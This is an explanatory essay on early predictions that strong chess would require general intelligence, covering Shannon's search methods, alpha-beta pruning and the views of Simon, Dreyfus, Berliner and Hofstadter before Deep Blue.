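# Predictions that master-level chess would require general intelligence, and the reaction to Deep Blue

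## How does a machine play chess, and what would it mean for chess to require general intelligence?

Chess is a board game for two players, with fixed rules, no dice and nothing hidden from either side. Between about 1950 and 1979, several scientists and writers held that a machine could play it very well only if it thought as people do. In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer that IBM had built to play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, many commentators then decided that chess had never been a test of general intelligence. Whether that conclusion was justified depends on how such machines choose their moves and on exactly what the earlier writers had claimed.

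General intelligence, in this debate, is the ability to cope with a wide and open range of tasks, including ones that nobody prepared the system for. A narrow system is built for a single task or a small family of tasks. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, drew much the same contrast for the "expert systems" of the 1980s, programs that applied a specialist's rules of thumb. They failed suddenly when a task went beyond what the programmers had anticipated, and worked best where the domain had clear boundaries, a complete description and little change. Chess has these three properties, which make it a promising domain for a narrow system, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

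### The game tree and its size

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon laid out the design that later programs built on. Each legal move in a position leads to a new position, where the opponent has legal replies, and so on. All these sequences of moves together form the game tree. A ply is one player's turn, so what chess players call a move, a turn by White and a turn by Black, is two plies.

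Since chess involves no chance and no hidden information, every position is either a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with best play. A machine could in principle find out which by following every branch to the end of the game and working backwards, but Shannon showed that this would take far too long. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that checked one sequence per microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. The computer scientist Tsan-sheng Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, estimates that modern hardware is about 10<sup>8</sup> times faster, which still leaves some 10<sup>82</sup> years.

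A program therefore has to stop early and estimate. It does this with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking any further ahead. Shannon's example works out a total for each side and subtracts Black's from White's. A queen adds 9 points to its owner's total, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king adds 200, more than everything else together, so that losing it outweighs any other gain. Each badly placed pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) subtracts half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth of a point. If White is a knight ahead but has two more doubled pawns than Black and five fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5, or +1.5, a modest advantage for White. Shannon offered the weights for badly placed pawns and legal moves as rough guesses, and held that chess principles of this sort have only statistical validity.

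In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the binary digits of the pile sizes determines which player can force a win, and Westinghouse exhibited a machine that played the game perfectly. Nobody knows such a formula for chess, so programs use a crude one that estimates how good a position is. They compensate for its crudeness by applying it to positions several plies (moves by one side) ahead and reasoning backwards to choose a move.

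The rule for reasoning backwards is minimax: choose the move with the best outcome on the assumption that the opponent also plays best. Take a tree two plies deep, in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function gives these scores to the nine end positions, with high numbers good for White:

- after move A: +1, +4, +6
- after move B: −7, +3, +8
- after move C: +5, −6, +2

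Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so move A is worth +1, move B −7 and move C −6, and White plays A. (These three values come from Shannon's diagram; the nine scores behind them are made up to fit.) The +8 after move B is the highest of the nine scores, but it doesn't affect White's choice because Black would never allow it.

The program can reach the same decision with less work. Suppose it has scored all three replies to move A and found that White can count on +1. The first reply it examines to move B scores −7. Black may have an even better reply, but move B is now worth at most −7 to White, which is already worse than move A, so the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to move C scores +5, so C could still be better than A. The second scores −6, which rules C out, and the program skips the third. It picks the same move after scoring six positions instead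 of nine.

This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two bounds, alpha and beta, that the program updates as it searches the tree. Each bound records the score that one side can already guarantee. The method discards only branches that cannot change the minimax choice. *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm* (Hart and Edwards, 1961) and *The α-β Heuristic* (Edwards and Hart, 1963), both memos from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), are early descriptions of it.

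How much it saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves, a point that Edwards and Hart stressed. If the program in the example takes B first, then C, then A, it has to score all nine positions. If it always tries the best move first, it needs only five. The general rule is a theorem that Hart and Edwards credited to a colleague named Levin. With *b* moves at every turn and an even number *n* of plies, the full tree has *b*<sup>n</sup> end positions, but under perfect ordering the program need examine only 2*b*<sup>n/2</sup> − 1 of them. (Their memo's proof consists of a joke about hand waving. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore later supplied a real one.)

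If each chess position has 30 legal moves (*b* = 30) and the program searches six moves ahead, three by each side (*n* = 6), the full tree has 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, end positions. Perfect pruning leaves 53,999 of them.

Shannon was writing before anyone had published the pruning method, so he had only the larger figure. He rounded it up to a billion and, at a very optimistic microsecond per position, got more than 16 minutes for each move. The machine would still look only three moves ahead, while by Shannon's estimate a world champion could sometimes work out a combination 15 or 20 moves deep. Without pruning, a search of twelve plies reaches about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> end positions, which would take some 17,000 years at the same speed. Perfect pruning cuts this to about 1.5 billion positions, or 24 minutes. The tree still grows exponentially, but pruning halves the exponent, so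 a program can look almost twice as far ahead for the same work.

The 53,999 is a minimum, though, that no program reaches in practice, because perfect ordering would require knowing the best move before searching for it. Hart and Edwards conservatively estimated the saving at between half and three quarters of the tree, which would still leave between 180 million and 365 million positions at six plies. Later programmers got closer to the minimum with simple tricks. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) describes two of them. A program can try captures first, since the refutation of a bad move is often a capture, and it can try early any move that has just refuted another line. The rest of the gain came from hardware. Deep Blue, at roughly 200 million positions a second, could have searched all 729 million in under four seconds.

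### Brute force and selection

Shannon distinguished two kinds of program. A Type A program follows every legal move to a fixed depth and then applies the evaluation function. This is brute-force search, even with alpha-beta pruning, because the skipped branches provably do not affect the result. A Type B program uses selective search. It examines only the moves that look promising, follows those further, and stops only where the position has settled.

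The last condition addresses a weakness of type A. If White captures a queen on the last ply of the search, the formula counts the queen as won, although Black is about to recapture. A fixed depth also causes an error called the horizon effect. Marsland gives a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by sacrificing four pawns, one after another. The sacrifices push the loss beyond the last ply the program examines, so the program scores the line as though Black had given up the pawns and saved the queen.

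The case for selection came from observing human players. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. In one session that Shannon cites, the master considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in all, compared with a billion for the type A program. Shannon's explanation was that a master remembers hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and that a resemblance to one of them guides the calculation towards the lines most likely to succeed.

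Shannon thought type B the better prospect and sketched two functions for it. One would test whether a position was stable enough to score. The other would rate which moves were worth examining, with high marks for checks, captures and attacks, and with standards that rose as the search went deeper. He also saw that a careless filter would discard moves that leave a piece where the opponent can take it, which look like blunders but are often very strong. Thirty-six years later, Marsland wrote that discarding moves because they look poor is unreliable and has no theoretical basis. Alpha-beta pruning skips a branch only when it is proven not to affect the result, whereas selective search relies on the program's judgement about chess. If that judgement is bad, the program will miss the key move however fast it runs. Selective search therefore seemed to need something like a chess player's understanding,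 and brute force offered a way around that need, if it could be made to work at all.

Chess has an unusually good measure of how well a program plays. Players have a numerical rating that rises when they do better than their opponents' ratings predict and falls when they do worse. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Under the usual formula, a player rated 200 points above another should score about 76 percent in a long series of games, counting a draw as half a win. Master level is about 2200 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and most grandmasters are rated 2500 or above, so a new master could expect about 15 points from 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2500. A rating summarizes results and carries no information about how the player or program found the moves.

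### Four claims about chess and intelligence

People who argued about chess machines often ran together four claims that need different evidence:

1. Strong chess requires general intelligence.
2. Strong chess requires humanlike methods.
3. A machine that plays chess well thereby thinks.
4. Chess is a good subject for research in artificial intelligence.

The first two are forms of the necessity claim, the claim that no machine could play at a given level without general intelligence or humanlike understanding.

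One narrow system that plays chess well is enough to refute the claim that playing well requires general intelligence. Proving the claim is harder, because decades of weak programs would show only that nobody had yet found another way, and a general system that played superbly would show only that general intelligence is sufficient, which few people doubted. The claim also has to specify a level of play, since a program rated 2200 doesn't refute a claim about world-championship chess.

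Shannon described a "dictionary" machine that holds every possible chess position, about 10<sup>43</sup> of them, with the correct move beside each. It would play perfectly by looking up each position, and it would have no intelligence at all. Nobody can build this machine, but it is logically possible, so the claim that master-level chess requires general intelligence cannot be a truth of logic. It has to be the claim that no machine people could actually build would play at that level without general intelligence. That was a prediction about engineering, and in 1950 a reasonable person could have accepted or rejected it.

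Defenders of the claim that chess requires general intelligence could reply that the intelligence was in the programmers, who chose the weights and wrote the rules. That is true of any chess program of Shannon's kind, but the claim was about what the machine must possess, not its makers. Shannon had also already noticed that a program might well beat its own designer if both had the same time to think.

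Refuting the claim about methods requires a strong program that finds its moves in a way people do not. A program that worked entirely from remembered patterns, as masters seem to, and was useless at everything else would refute the claim about generality but not the one about methods. The evidence on methods also comes in degrees, because minimax is partly borrowed from people. Shannon presented it as a formal version of what players do when they work through a line and judge where it ends. A brute-force program leaves out the selection that cuts a billion positions to 44. Shannon wanted more selection than type A allowed, but he advised fitting the strategy to the computer's strengths, speed and accuracy, rather than modeling it on people.

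The claim that strong chess requires thinking has the same logical form as the first claim, since it means that whatever plays strong chess thinks. The two claims differ in how they could be tested. If general intelligence is the ability to cope with many tasks, one can test a chess machine for it by setting the machine other tasks. There is no agreed test for thinking, so a match result cannot decide the question, and someone who sees a machine win may either credit it with thought or, as Shannon foresaw, narrow the meaning of the word. The dictionary machine is again the clearest counterexample, because looking up an answer is about as far from thinking as one can get. It refutes the claim that good play amounts to thinking no matter how the player produces it. It does not refute the more careful view that only some ways of playing well involve thought. On that view, one has to look inside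 the machine to tell whether it thinks.

The claim that chess is a good subject for research is about usefulness, and it can be true even if the other three claims are false. Shannon hoped that chess would serve as a wedge into other problems, from designing electrical filters and routing telephone calls to translating languages and orchestrating melodies. He liked chess because its rules and goal are sharply defined and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. A long record of chess research whose methods worked nowhere else would count against this claim, as would faster progress from the same effort spent on another problem. By 1986 the record was mixed. Marsland valued chess as a test vehicle for search algorithms because it is well defined and has absolute measures of performance. But he also noted that chess programs were still the main application of alpha-beta pruning, and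 a technique used mostly in the field that produced it is weak evidence that chess research helps with other problems.

A problem of the kind described in the first claim is now called "AI-complete". The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applies the term to problems whose solution requires first building a machine with human-level intelligence. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", a computer science label for the hardest problems in a certain large class. A fast solution to any one of these problems would lead to fast solutions to all the others. The Jargon File's entry gives human-level vision and language understanding as examples of AI-complete problems, but doesn't include chess.

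Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* tries to make the idea precise. It defines a problem as AI-complete if people can solve it and every other problem people can solve can be efficiently translated into it. Conversation qualifies because one can ask a conversation partner any question. A starting position on a standard chessboard can hold only a limited amount of information, so one cannot pose an arbitrary question as a chess problem, and chess is therefore not AI-complete. This shows that a chess machine could not be used to solve every other problem by translating it into chess. The people who predicted that chess would require general intelligence were making a slightly different claim, that anyone who managed to build a strong chess machine would have to build a general one to do it. Yampolskiy was also writing when programs could already beat every human player.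 Most of the predictions about chess were made before Fanya Montalvo proposed the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s, so the people who made them could not have used it, though some of them believed something very close to it.

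## Who said before 1979 that strong chess would need humanlike thinking?

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, made an early statement that sounds like the necessity claim. In a 1946 proposal for building such a computer, he wrote that it could fairly easily be made to play a rather bad game of chess, and that the game would be bad because chess requires intelligence. He added that a machine might be able to show intelligence if its makers accepted an occasional serious mistake, and that such a machine could probably play very good chess. He seems to have used "intelligence" in the modest sense of acting on methods that usually work but carry no guarantee, which any program with an evaluation function does, however narrow the program is.

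Turing later wrote out a set of rules for choosing chess moves and carried them out by hand, because he had no working program. Each move took him half an hour or more, and in 1952 the rules lost to a colleague, Alick Glennie, in 29 moves. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he had hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields and wondered where to begin. He wrote that many people favored something abstract like chess, while others would give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He didn't know which was right and thought both worth trying. This is a weak version of the claim that chess is a good subject for research.

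The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had less faith in search. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he described a machine that would look a limited number of moves ahead, score the positions and choose by minimax, much as Shannon proposed in more detail soon afterwards. Wiener expected it to beat stupid or careless players but almost certainly lose to careful, skilled ones. He noted that it might still be as good as most people, since most people play chess badly. His forecast covers only one design at the speeds he could imagine, not what a better machine would need. But anyone who argues that strong chess needs humanlike thinking has to start from a similar forecast, because if search alone could produce strong play, nothing else would be necessary.

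Claude Shannon's remark about chess and thinking is the one people quote most, and it is easy to misread because it sets no condition on how a chess machine has to work. Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. One was that people generally consider skilful play to require thinking, so a solution would force us either to admit that thinking can be mechanized or to restrict our concept of thinking further. He was reporting common opinion, and he didn't recommend either option. Both options concern what people would say after somebody had built the machine, and Shannon's stated thesis was that existing types of computer could play a "tolerably good" game.

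This had not always been the common opinion. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Maelzel automaton, a supposed chess machine. He correctly concluded that a person hidden inside was operating it, partly because it sometimes lost and he thought a true machine would always win. Shannon pointed out that this reasoning was mistaken, because it is much harder to build a machine that always wins than one that sometimes wins.

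### Goals, rules of thumb and a ten-year forecast

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, told a meeting of operations researchers that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, and they published it together the next year. They also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

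Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence that led to the forecasts. One computer was designing small electric motors to customers' specifications, another played checkers fairly well, several were programmed with the rudiments of chess, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois was composing music. Simon extrapolated from these achievements and from the speed of the research. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a person who had seen the articles on the RAND chess program behind the forecast and laughed at it "because I knew too much about chess". A Soviet researcher, however, called the prediction conservative.

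The forecast gives a date but doesn't describe how the champion would work. It lists chess, theorems and music as separate achievements, without implying that one program would have to manage all of them. Simon did say that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he didn't make this a condition for winning at chess.

*Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, which Newell and Simon wrote with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw in 1958, contains the sentence that comes closest to making chess a test of intelligence. They called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would "seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also considered the possibility of a device that would be to human chess what the wheel is to the human leg. It would be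 effective, perhaps quite simple, and useless for understanding how people think. Newell, Shaw and Simon saw no such device in sight, but they did not rule one out. They were betting on the most promising route to strong play, not claiming that good chess must bring much of the rest of intelligence with it.

Their own program followed the human route. It worked from a list of goals, such as keeping the balance of material, controlling the center and developing the pieces, that is, bringing them into play from their starting squares. The program chose a move in roughly this way:

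1. It examined the position to see which goals mattered there and put them in order of importance.
2. Each goal had its own routine for proposing moves. The routine for the center, for example, proposed advancing a central pawn two squares. A move that served no current goal never came up.
3. For each proposal, the program looked at replies that might upset one of the goals, and continued until the position was settled with respect to all of them.
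4. It scored the end position separately for each goal. When it compared two moves, the most important goal decided, and the next one counted only in case of a tie.
5. It could stop at the first move that was good enough and leave the rest unexamined.

Suppose no piece is under attack and the routine for the center proposes a pawn advance. If Black can reply by winning the pawn, the move scores badly on material, and no gain in the center can make up for it. Shannon's evaluation function, by contrast, adds everything up, so enough small advantages can outweigh a pawn.

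Rules of thumb like these, which often help and sometimes fail, are called heuristics, and they cut the tree drastically. Alex Bernstein's program at IBM, from about the same time, kept only the seven most plausible moves at each turn and looked four plies ahead. This gave 2,401 end positions, compared with 810,000 for a full search with 30 legal moves at each turn. A group at Los Alamos had instead searched every move to four plies, though on a six-by-six board without bishops. Newell, Shaw and Simon judged that all three programs played at about the same mediocre level for about the same computing time, even though the selective ones should have had a large advantage.

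Most of what we know about what followed comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a hostile critic. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) traced the goal-driven program through the publications about it. In 1958 its makers described it as good in the opening but not fully debugged. In October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Meanwhile its reputation grew. In 1959 Wiener told a philosophy conference that machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies until some point in the middle game, though no program of the time came close to doing so.

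Simon continued to believe in heuristics. In 1962 he and Peter Simon argued that expert players find combinations because they search selectively, not because they think faster or remember more than other people. Although this was a claim about people, their evidence came from a program for attacks in which every move gives check, which leaves the defender very few legal replies. Dreyfus fairly objected that such attacks are a poor guide to the rest of the game.

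When the ten years were up, no computer was close to becoming chess champion. Simon never treated this as a serious failure. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called the four forecasts a "highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons. Elsewhere he played down the delay as a small error factor. This explanation is thin because it treats the mistake as one of timing only, although the champion that arrived forty years after the talk relied much more on brute force than on the kind of heuristics he had in mind.

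### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, where Newell and Shaw had worked on their program, and he used much of it to attack them and Simon. His argument about chess starts from a transcript Newell and Simon had published of a player thinking aloud. The player says he notices an undefended rook, then works through moves to see whether he can win it. Dreyfus called the second activity "counting out" and agreed that a computer can do it, but he asked how the player had noticed the rook.

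One explanation for how the player noticed the rook is that he checked every piece in turn, perhaps unconsciously. Dreyfus thought this was incompatible with the evidence that people consider fewer than 100 positions for a move. He also objected to the idea of unconscious search in general. If the search is fast and accurate, he saw no reason for it to stop at the rook instead of continuing until it found the best move. If it is inaccurate, he didn't see what the player would gain by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. He concluded that noticing the rook is a different kind of activity, "zeroing in", in which the player's partial awareness of the whole board makes one area look promising or dangerous.

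This is a good argument that people do more than search, but a weaker one about computers. A fast routine could mark every undefended piece before the search begins, and a player's brain may do something similar, quickly and in parallel, leaving only the calculation to conscious thought. Even if computers could not zero in, they might still play strong chess.

Dreyfus meant his second argument to rule this out. A program that prunes its tree needs to know which pieces are in danger. But whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, whether capturing it would expose a king, and so on, and some of these factors depend in turn on which other pieces are in danger. The program plays crudely if the programmer cuts the definition short, and can't play at all if he tries to include everything, because the definition becomes circular. People avoid this circularity by making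 "danger" only as precise as the moment requires. At that point, Dreyfus wrote, the limits of a heuristic chess program become "a matter of principle" and not just of practice.

Brute-force search avoids the dilemma because a program that examines every legal move doesn't need a definition of danger. If the opponent can win a piece within the depth of the search, the program will find the capture and can detect the loss with a crude count of material. Dreyfus replied that the search grows exponentially, so a computer could not look far enough ahead in chess to form a reliable judgment. His argument of principle therefore depended on an estimate of what computers could do in practice.

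Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four areas and thought two of them suitable for digital computers. He put checkers in one of these because a program could search as far as twenty moves deep, enough to play a good game. He put chess and go in an area that was programmable "to only a small extent", because players had to combine global intuition with counting out. He conceded that the two groups of games were alike in principle, but held that a difference of degree became a difference of kind in practice. A large enough increase in speed could therefore move chess into a suitable area. In a footnote he observed that wherever someone had compared heuristic programs with non-heuristic ones, in chess among other fields, the non-heuristic ones had done as well or better. He used this against Simon and didn't take it as a hint about how chess programs might develop.

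### Did Dreyfus say that machines would never play well?

Dreyfus got into trouble for writing that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a much better program than earlier ones, written by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and lost. Simon later described the game as a cliffhanger between two weak players. Dreyfus was losing, then found a way to threaten the program's queen. The program kept giving check until it could force an exchange of queens, then mated him in the middle of the board.

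Supporters of artificial intelligence were delighted. Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* repeated the story and attributed to Dreyfus the claim that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. In a note in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus protested that he had only correctly reported the state of the art in 1965.

Dreyfus was right about the 1965 sentence, which is in the present tense and directly follows Newell, Shaw and Simon's own verdict that the programs were mediocre. He called himself a rank amateur and had never offered his own play as a standard. The game showed at most that a program could now beat a weak player, which doesn't contradict the sentence.

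But Dreyfus also made predictions of his own. In the summary of his 1965 report, he wrote that significant progress in the area that includes chess would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, for which the only known model was the human brain. In his 1972 book, he noted that Mac Hack had lost all its tournament games in the previous two years and seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", which he said was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. Near the end of the book, he wrote that he saw no prospect of a piecemeal breakthrough to adult human performance in any isolated field, including game playing. He argued that each field depends on the human way of being in the world, which was unprogrammable in principle "using presently conceivable techniques".

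That is very nearly the full necessity claim. If adult performance at games depends on a person's whole way of being in the world, nobody can build the chess player without building most of that way of being. But Dreyfus allowed that an artificial being with a body and components sufficiently like ours could be intelligent, so his objection was to digital computers and not to machines as such. He also thought that fixed long-range objectives might help game-playing programs, and he never named a level of play that they would fail to reach. A reader in 1972 could reasonably have taken him to predict that no digital computer would play master-level chess, but he had not said so explicitly.

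The other side was hardly more careful. Seymour Papert, a leader of the MIT laboratory, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, where a chapter headed "Liars?" addressed the charge that Simon had hidden the program's difficulties. Papert also defended the ten-year forecast as a reasonable statement of a possible goal for the near future, a much weaker claim than Simon's prediction. In October 1968 the British researcher Donald Michie wrote that machines could already play at championship level. By Dreyfus's reckoning, the best program four years later was still a class C amateur, rated at most 1599 on the US scale, about 600 points below master level. De Groot, the psychologist who had studied how masters think, had said in 1964 that he did not have much hope of substantial improvement. The Scottish player David Levy bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within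 ten years. These were doubts about the rate of progress, and one could share them without holding any view about what chess requires.

### Copying the master

People who wanted to build strong programs also argued for human methods. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, published *A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess* in 1968. He believed that a good program would need "essentially the same methods as those used by men". He expected it to need to recognize patterns, set subgoals on the way to winning, and use principles that can be put into words, such as placing rooks on open files, as human players do.

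Good was answering, among other things, the suspicion that chess is too simple a problem to require much intelligence. Chess is trivial in the abstract theory of games, because every position is already won, lost or drawn. Shannon had joked about this with two players of unlimited intellect, Mr. A and Mr. B, who draw for colors and look at the pieces, after which one of them resigns or they agree to a draw. Chess is difficult only for players who can't see to the end of the game tree, and Good pointed out that this includes every real player, human or mechanical.

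The step from there to human methods is less secure. People and computers both have limits, but different ones. A master can examine a few dozen positions and recognize a great many patterns, while a computer of the 1960s could examine far more positions but recognized hardly any patterns. The best way to play under one set of limits need not be the best under another, which is why Shannon had advised programmers to exploit the computer's speed and accuracy. Good was still making the necessity claim about methods, since he described what a good program would have to do, and one strong program that did something else would refute him. He stated this as a belief, and his wording doesn't specify how strong a "good" program would be.

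Mikhail Botvinnik, world champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, was also an electrical engineer, and he spent much of his later life trying to turn a master's thinking into a program. His book *Computers, Chess and Long-Range Planning* came out in English in 1970. Botvinnik's program would begin with a target, such as an enemy piece, and find the paths its own pieces could take to reach it. It would then add the pieces that could help or interfere in time, and search only the moves that could affect the outcome of this local fight.

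The design depends on Botvinnik's conviction that masters play well because they ignore nearly everything, and that a computer should learn to do the same. He recommended this humanlike method as the way to strong play, but it consists of definite rules about pieces, paths and squares, which would be of no use for holding a conversation. He also thought chess was a good subject for research because he hoped to apply the same kind of planning to other problems, such as economic management. None of this commits him to the view that a strong program would need general intelligence.

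### The horizon effect and Berliner's conditions

Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence (postal) chess who had become a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, made the most technical case against brute force. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) set out requirements that existing programs failed to meet and outlined a model that he thought could be extended to master level. Despite its title, the paper was not a formal statement that master-level chess required humanlike thinking. Berliner expanded the argument in his doctoral thesis the following year.

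By 1974, chess programs had not improved for about five years. In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) noted that Mac Hack had reached class C, just below the median for tournament players, and that no program since had kept a stable rating above that class. He took this as a sign that the usual design was near its limits. That design searched about five plies ahead, followed captures a little further, and then applied an evaluation function.

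Berliner's main evidence was the horizon effect. Other programmers had noticed examples of it, but he named it and analyzed its causes. In one of his positions, a Black pawn attacks a White bishop at the edge of the board. The bishop can retreat to only one useful square, where Black will trap it by advancing another pawn. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* uses the same position and says that any human player sees immediately that the bishop is lost.

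Now let a program search three plies and then check only for captures:

- If White retreats the bishop at once, Black's trapping move is the second ply. White has one more move, which doesn't help, and the check for captures then shows that the bishop falls. The program scores the line as the loss of a bishop.
- If White first pushes a pawn that attacks a knight, Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White retreats the bishop on the third ply, and the search stops. No capture wins the bishop at that moment, because the trapping move is not a capture. The program scores the line as the loss of a pawn.

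The program therefore gives up the pawn. On its next turn, the search reaches two plies further and again finds the loss of the bishop. The program then looks for something else to sacrifice to delay that loss, and Berliner expected it to give up a rook for a bishop. He had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves in a row and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

Searching deeper doesn't fix the fault, because the program can still push the loss beyond the new limit as long as it has material left to sacrifice. Greenblatt had tried extending the line that looked best by another two plies. Berliner observed that this reveals the postponed loss in the example but fails against threats that take two or more moves to carry out.

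He also described a reverse form, the positive horizon effect, in which the program takes an advantage too early because its search is too shallow to show that waiting would gain more. In one endgame, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply search selects pushing it immediately, which forces Black to give up a knight for it. Two quiet bishop moves first would have let the pawn become a queen without allowing Black that exchange.

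Berliner's other conditions concerned planning and depth. He predicted that in a simple king-and-pawn position, every program of the day would move its king to the middle of the board, because the evaluation function rewarded a central king, and then make aimless moves. Even a poor human player would look for a target and move the king round to attack it. He wanted a program to have aims for the whole board, separate from its calculation of immediate threats.

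Berliner estimated from experience that a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. One of his examples is a 19-ply combination, beginning with a queen sacrifice, that a former world champion found while playing twenty games at once. Berliner thought 99 percent of masters would solve it. A program that tries ten moves at every turn has 100,000 lines of play to search at five plies and 10<sup>14</sup> at 14 plies. Perfect alpha-beta pruning would reduce the larger number to about 20 million, but no program achieves perfect pruning, and even 20 million positions was a lot for a 1973 computer to examine for one move.

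Berliner's answer was to give the program more knowledge. His program, CAPS-II, recorded which pieces were tied to which duties. When a line of play failed, it identified the cause and considered only moves that might remove it. It looked at between 1.5 and 3 moves per position on average. At two moves per position, a 14-ply search covers only 16,384 lines. In practice, CAPS-II regularly searched to ten plies and solved tactical problems that its rivals could not. Berliner admitted that it still played worse than they did, because it had little knowledge beyond tactics.

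These are good reasons to think that the programs of 1973 would not reach master level by searching a ply or two deeper, but they don't show that a much deeper search would fail. The horizon effect never goes away, but pushing a loss beyond the reach of a 12-ply search takes a much longer chain of delaying sacrifices, and many positions don't offer one. Berliner's strongest point was the size of the tree, and that too was about the speed of computers. He thought a master program needed knowledge of chess, and a narrow system can have plenty of that.

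Ten people discussed here, counting Newell, Shaw and Simon separately, had a considered view on what chess machines would need or what their success would mean. Dreyfus came close to claiming that strong chess would require general intelligence, but he limited the claim to digital computers and never specified a level of play. Good claimed that strong chess would require humanlike methods. The other eight made weaker claims.

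## What did Hofstadter predict in Gödel, Escher, Bach, and on what evidence?

Douglas Hofstadter, an American computer scientist who had trained as a physicist, published *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979. The book, which won a Pulitzer Prize the following year, is about how a mind could arise from mindless parts, and it also covers logic, music and molecular biology. Chapter XIX, on the prospects for artificial intelligence, ends with ten "Questions and Speculations". Hofstadter declined to call the speculations answers and warned that he might change his opinions as he learned more.

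In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter asks whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone. He speculates that there will not, because any program that good would have general intelligence and do more than play chess. It would also be "just as temperamental as people", and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Hofstadter stated the claim that strong chess requires general intelligence more plainly than anyone before him. Dreyfus had come close, but he did not name a level of play that computers would fail to reach. Hofstadter set that level at beating everyone, so a program that played at master strength, or even beat most grandmasters, would not test his prediction.

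Dreyfus and Hofstadter agreed about little else. Dreyfus thought digital computers could not have the kind of intelligence adults bring to games. Hofstadter, who regarded Dreyfus as an opponent, thought a program could have it, because a brain is a physical object and a computer can in principle simulate one. Dreyfus's view gave reason to expect that no computer would become chess champion, while Hofstadter's allowed for a computer champion, but only a generally intelligent one, with a mind like a person's.

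### Jumping out of the system

Hofstadter gives his reason in two sentences, which rely on an idea he introduces in Chapter I with a puzzle. The player starts with the string MI and tries to produce the string MU, using four rules:

- If a string ends in I, the player may add a U.
- The player may double everything after the M.
- The player may replace III with U.
- The player may delete UU.

Most people begin by applying the rules, turning MI into MII, then MIIII, then MUI. After a while they notice that every string begins with M, or that some strings keep coming back, and they start to wonder whether anyone can reach MU.

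Hofstadter shows in Chapter IX that nobody can produce MU, by tracking the number of I's. The number starts at one. Adding a U or deleting UU leaves it unchanged, the doubling rule doubles it, and replacing III with U reduces it by three. None of these steps can turn a number that isn't divisible by three into one that is, and MU would require zero I's, which is divisible by three.

A program that only applied the rules would keep producing strings forever. One has to stop making strings and think about the rules themselves to discover that the task is impossible. Hofstadter calls this jumping out of the system, and he considers the ability to step back from a task and survey it an inherent property of intelligence.

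Hofstadter also describes a program at a computer chess tournament in Canada that resigned when its position was hopeless, instead of playing on to checkmate. It was the weakest program in the tournament and lost every game. He comments that the program could leave "the system" if that means making moves in a chess game, but not if it means whatever the programmers had told the computer to do.

With this background, the argument in Chapter XIX goes as follows:

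1. A program that can beat everyone at chess must have real intelligence.
2. Real intelligence depends on an overview of one's own activity.
3. Having that overview means being able to jump out of the system, at least roughly to the extent that people can.
4. Nobody can confine a program with this ability to chess.
5. So no program that can beat everyone will be only a chess player.

Hofstadter states all of this except the first premise, that beating everyone takes real intelligence. He assumes that premise, which is false for chess.

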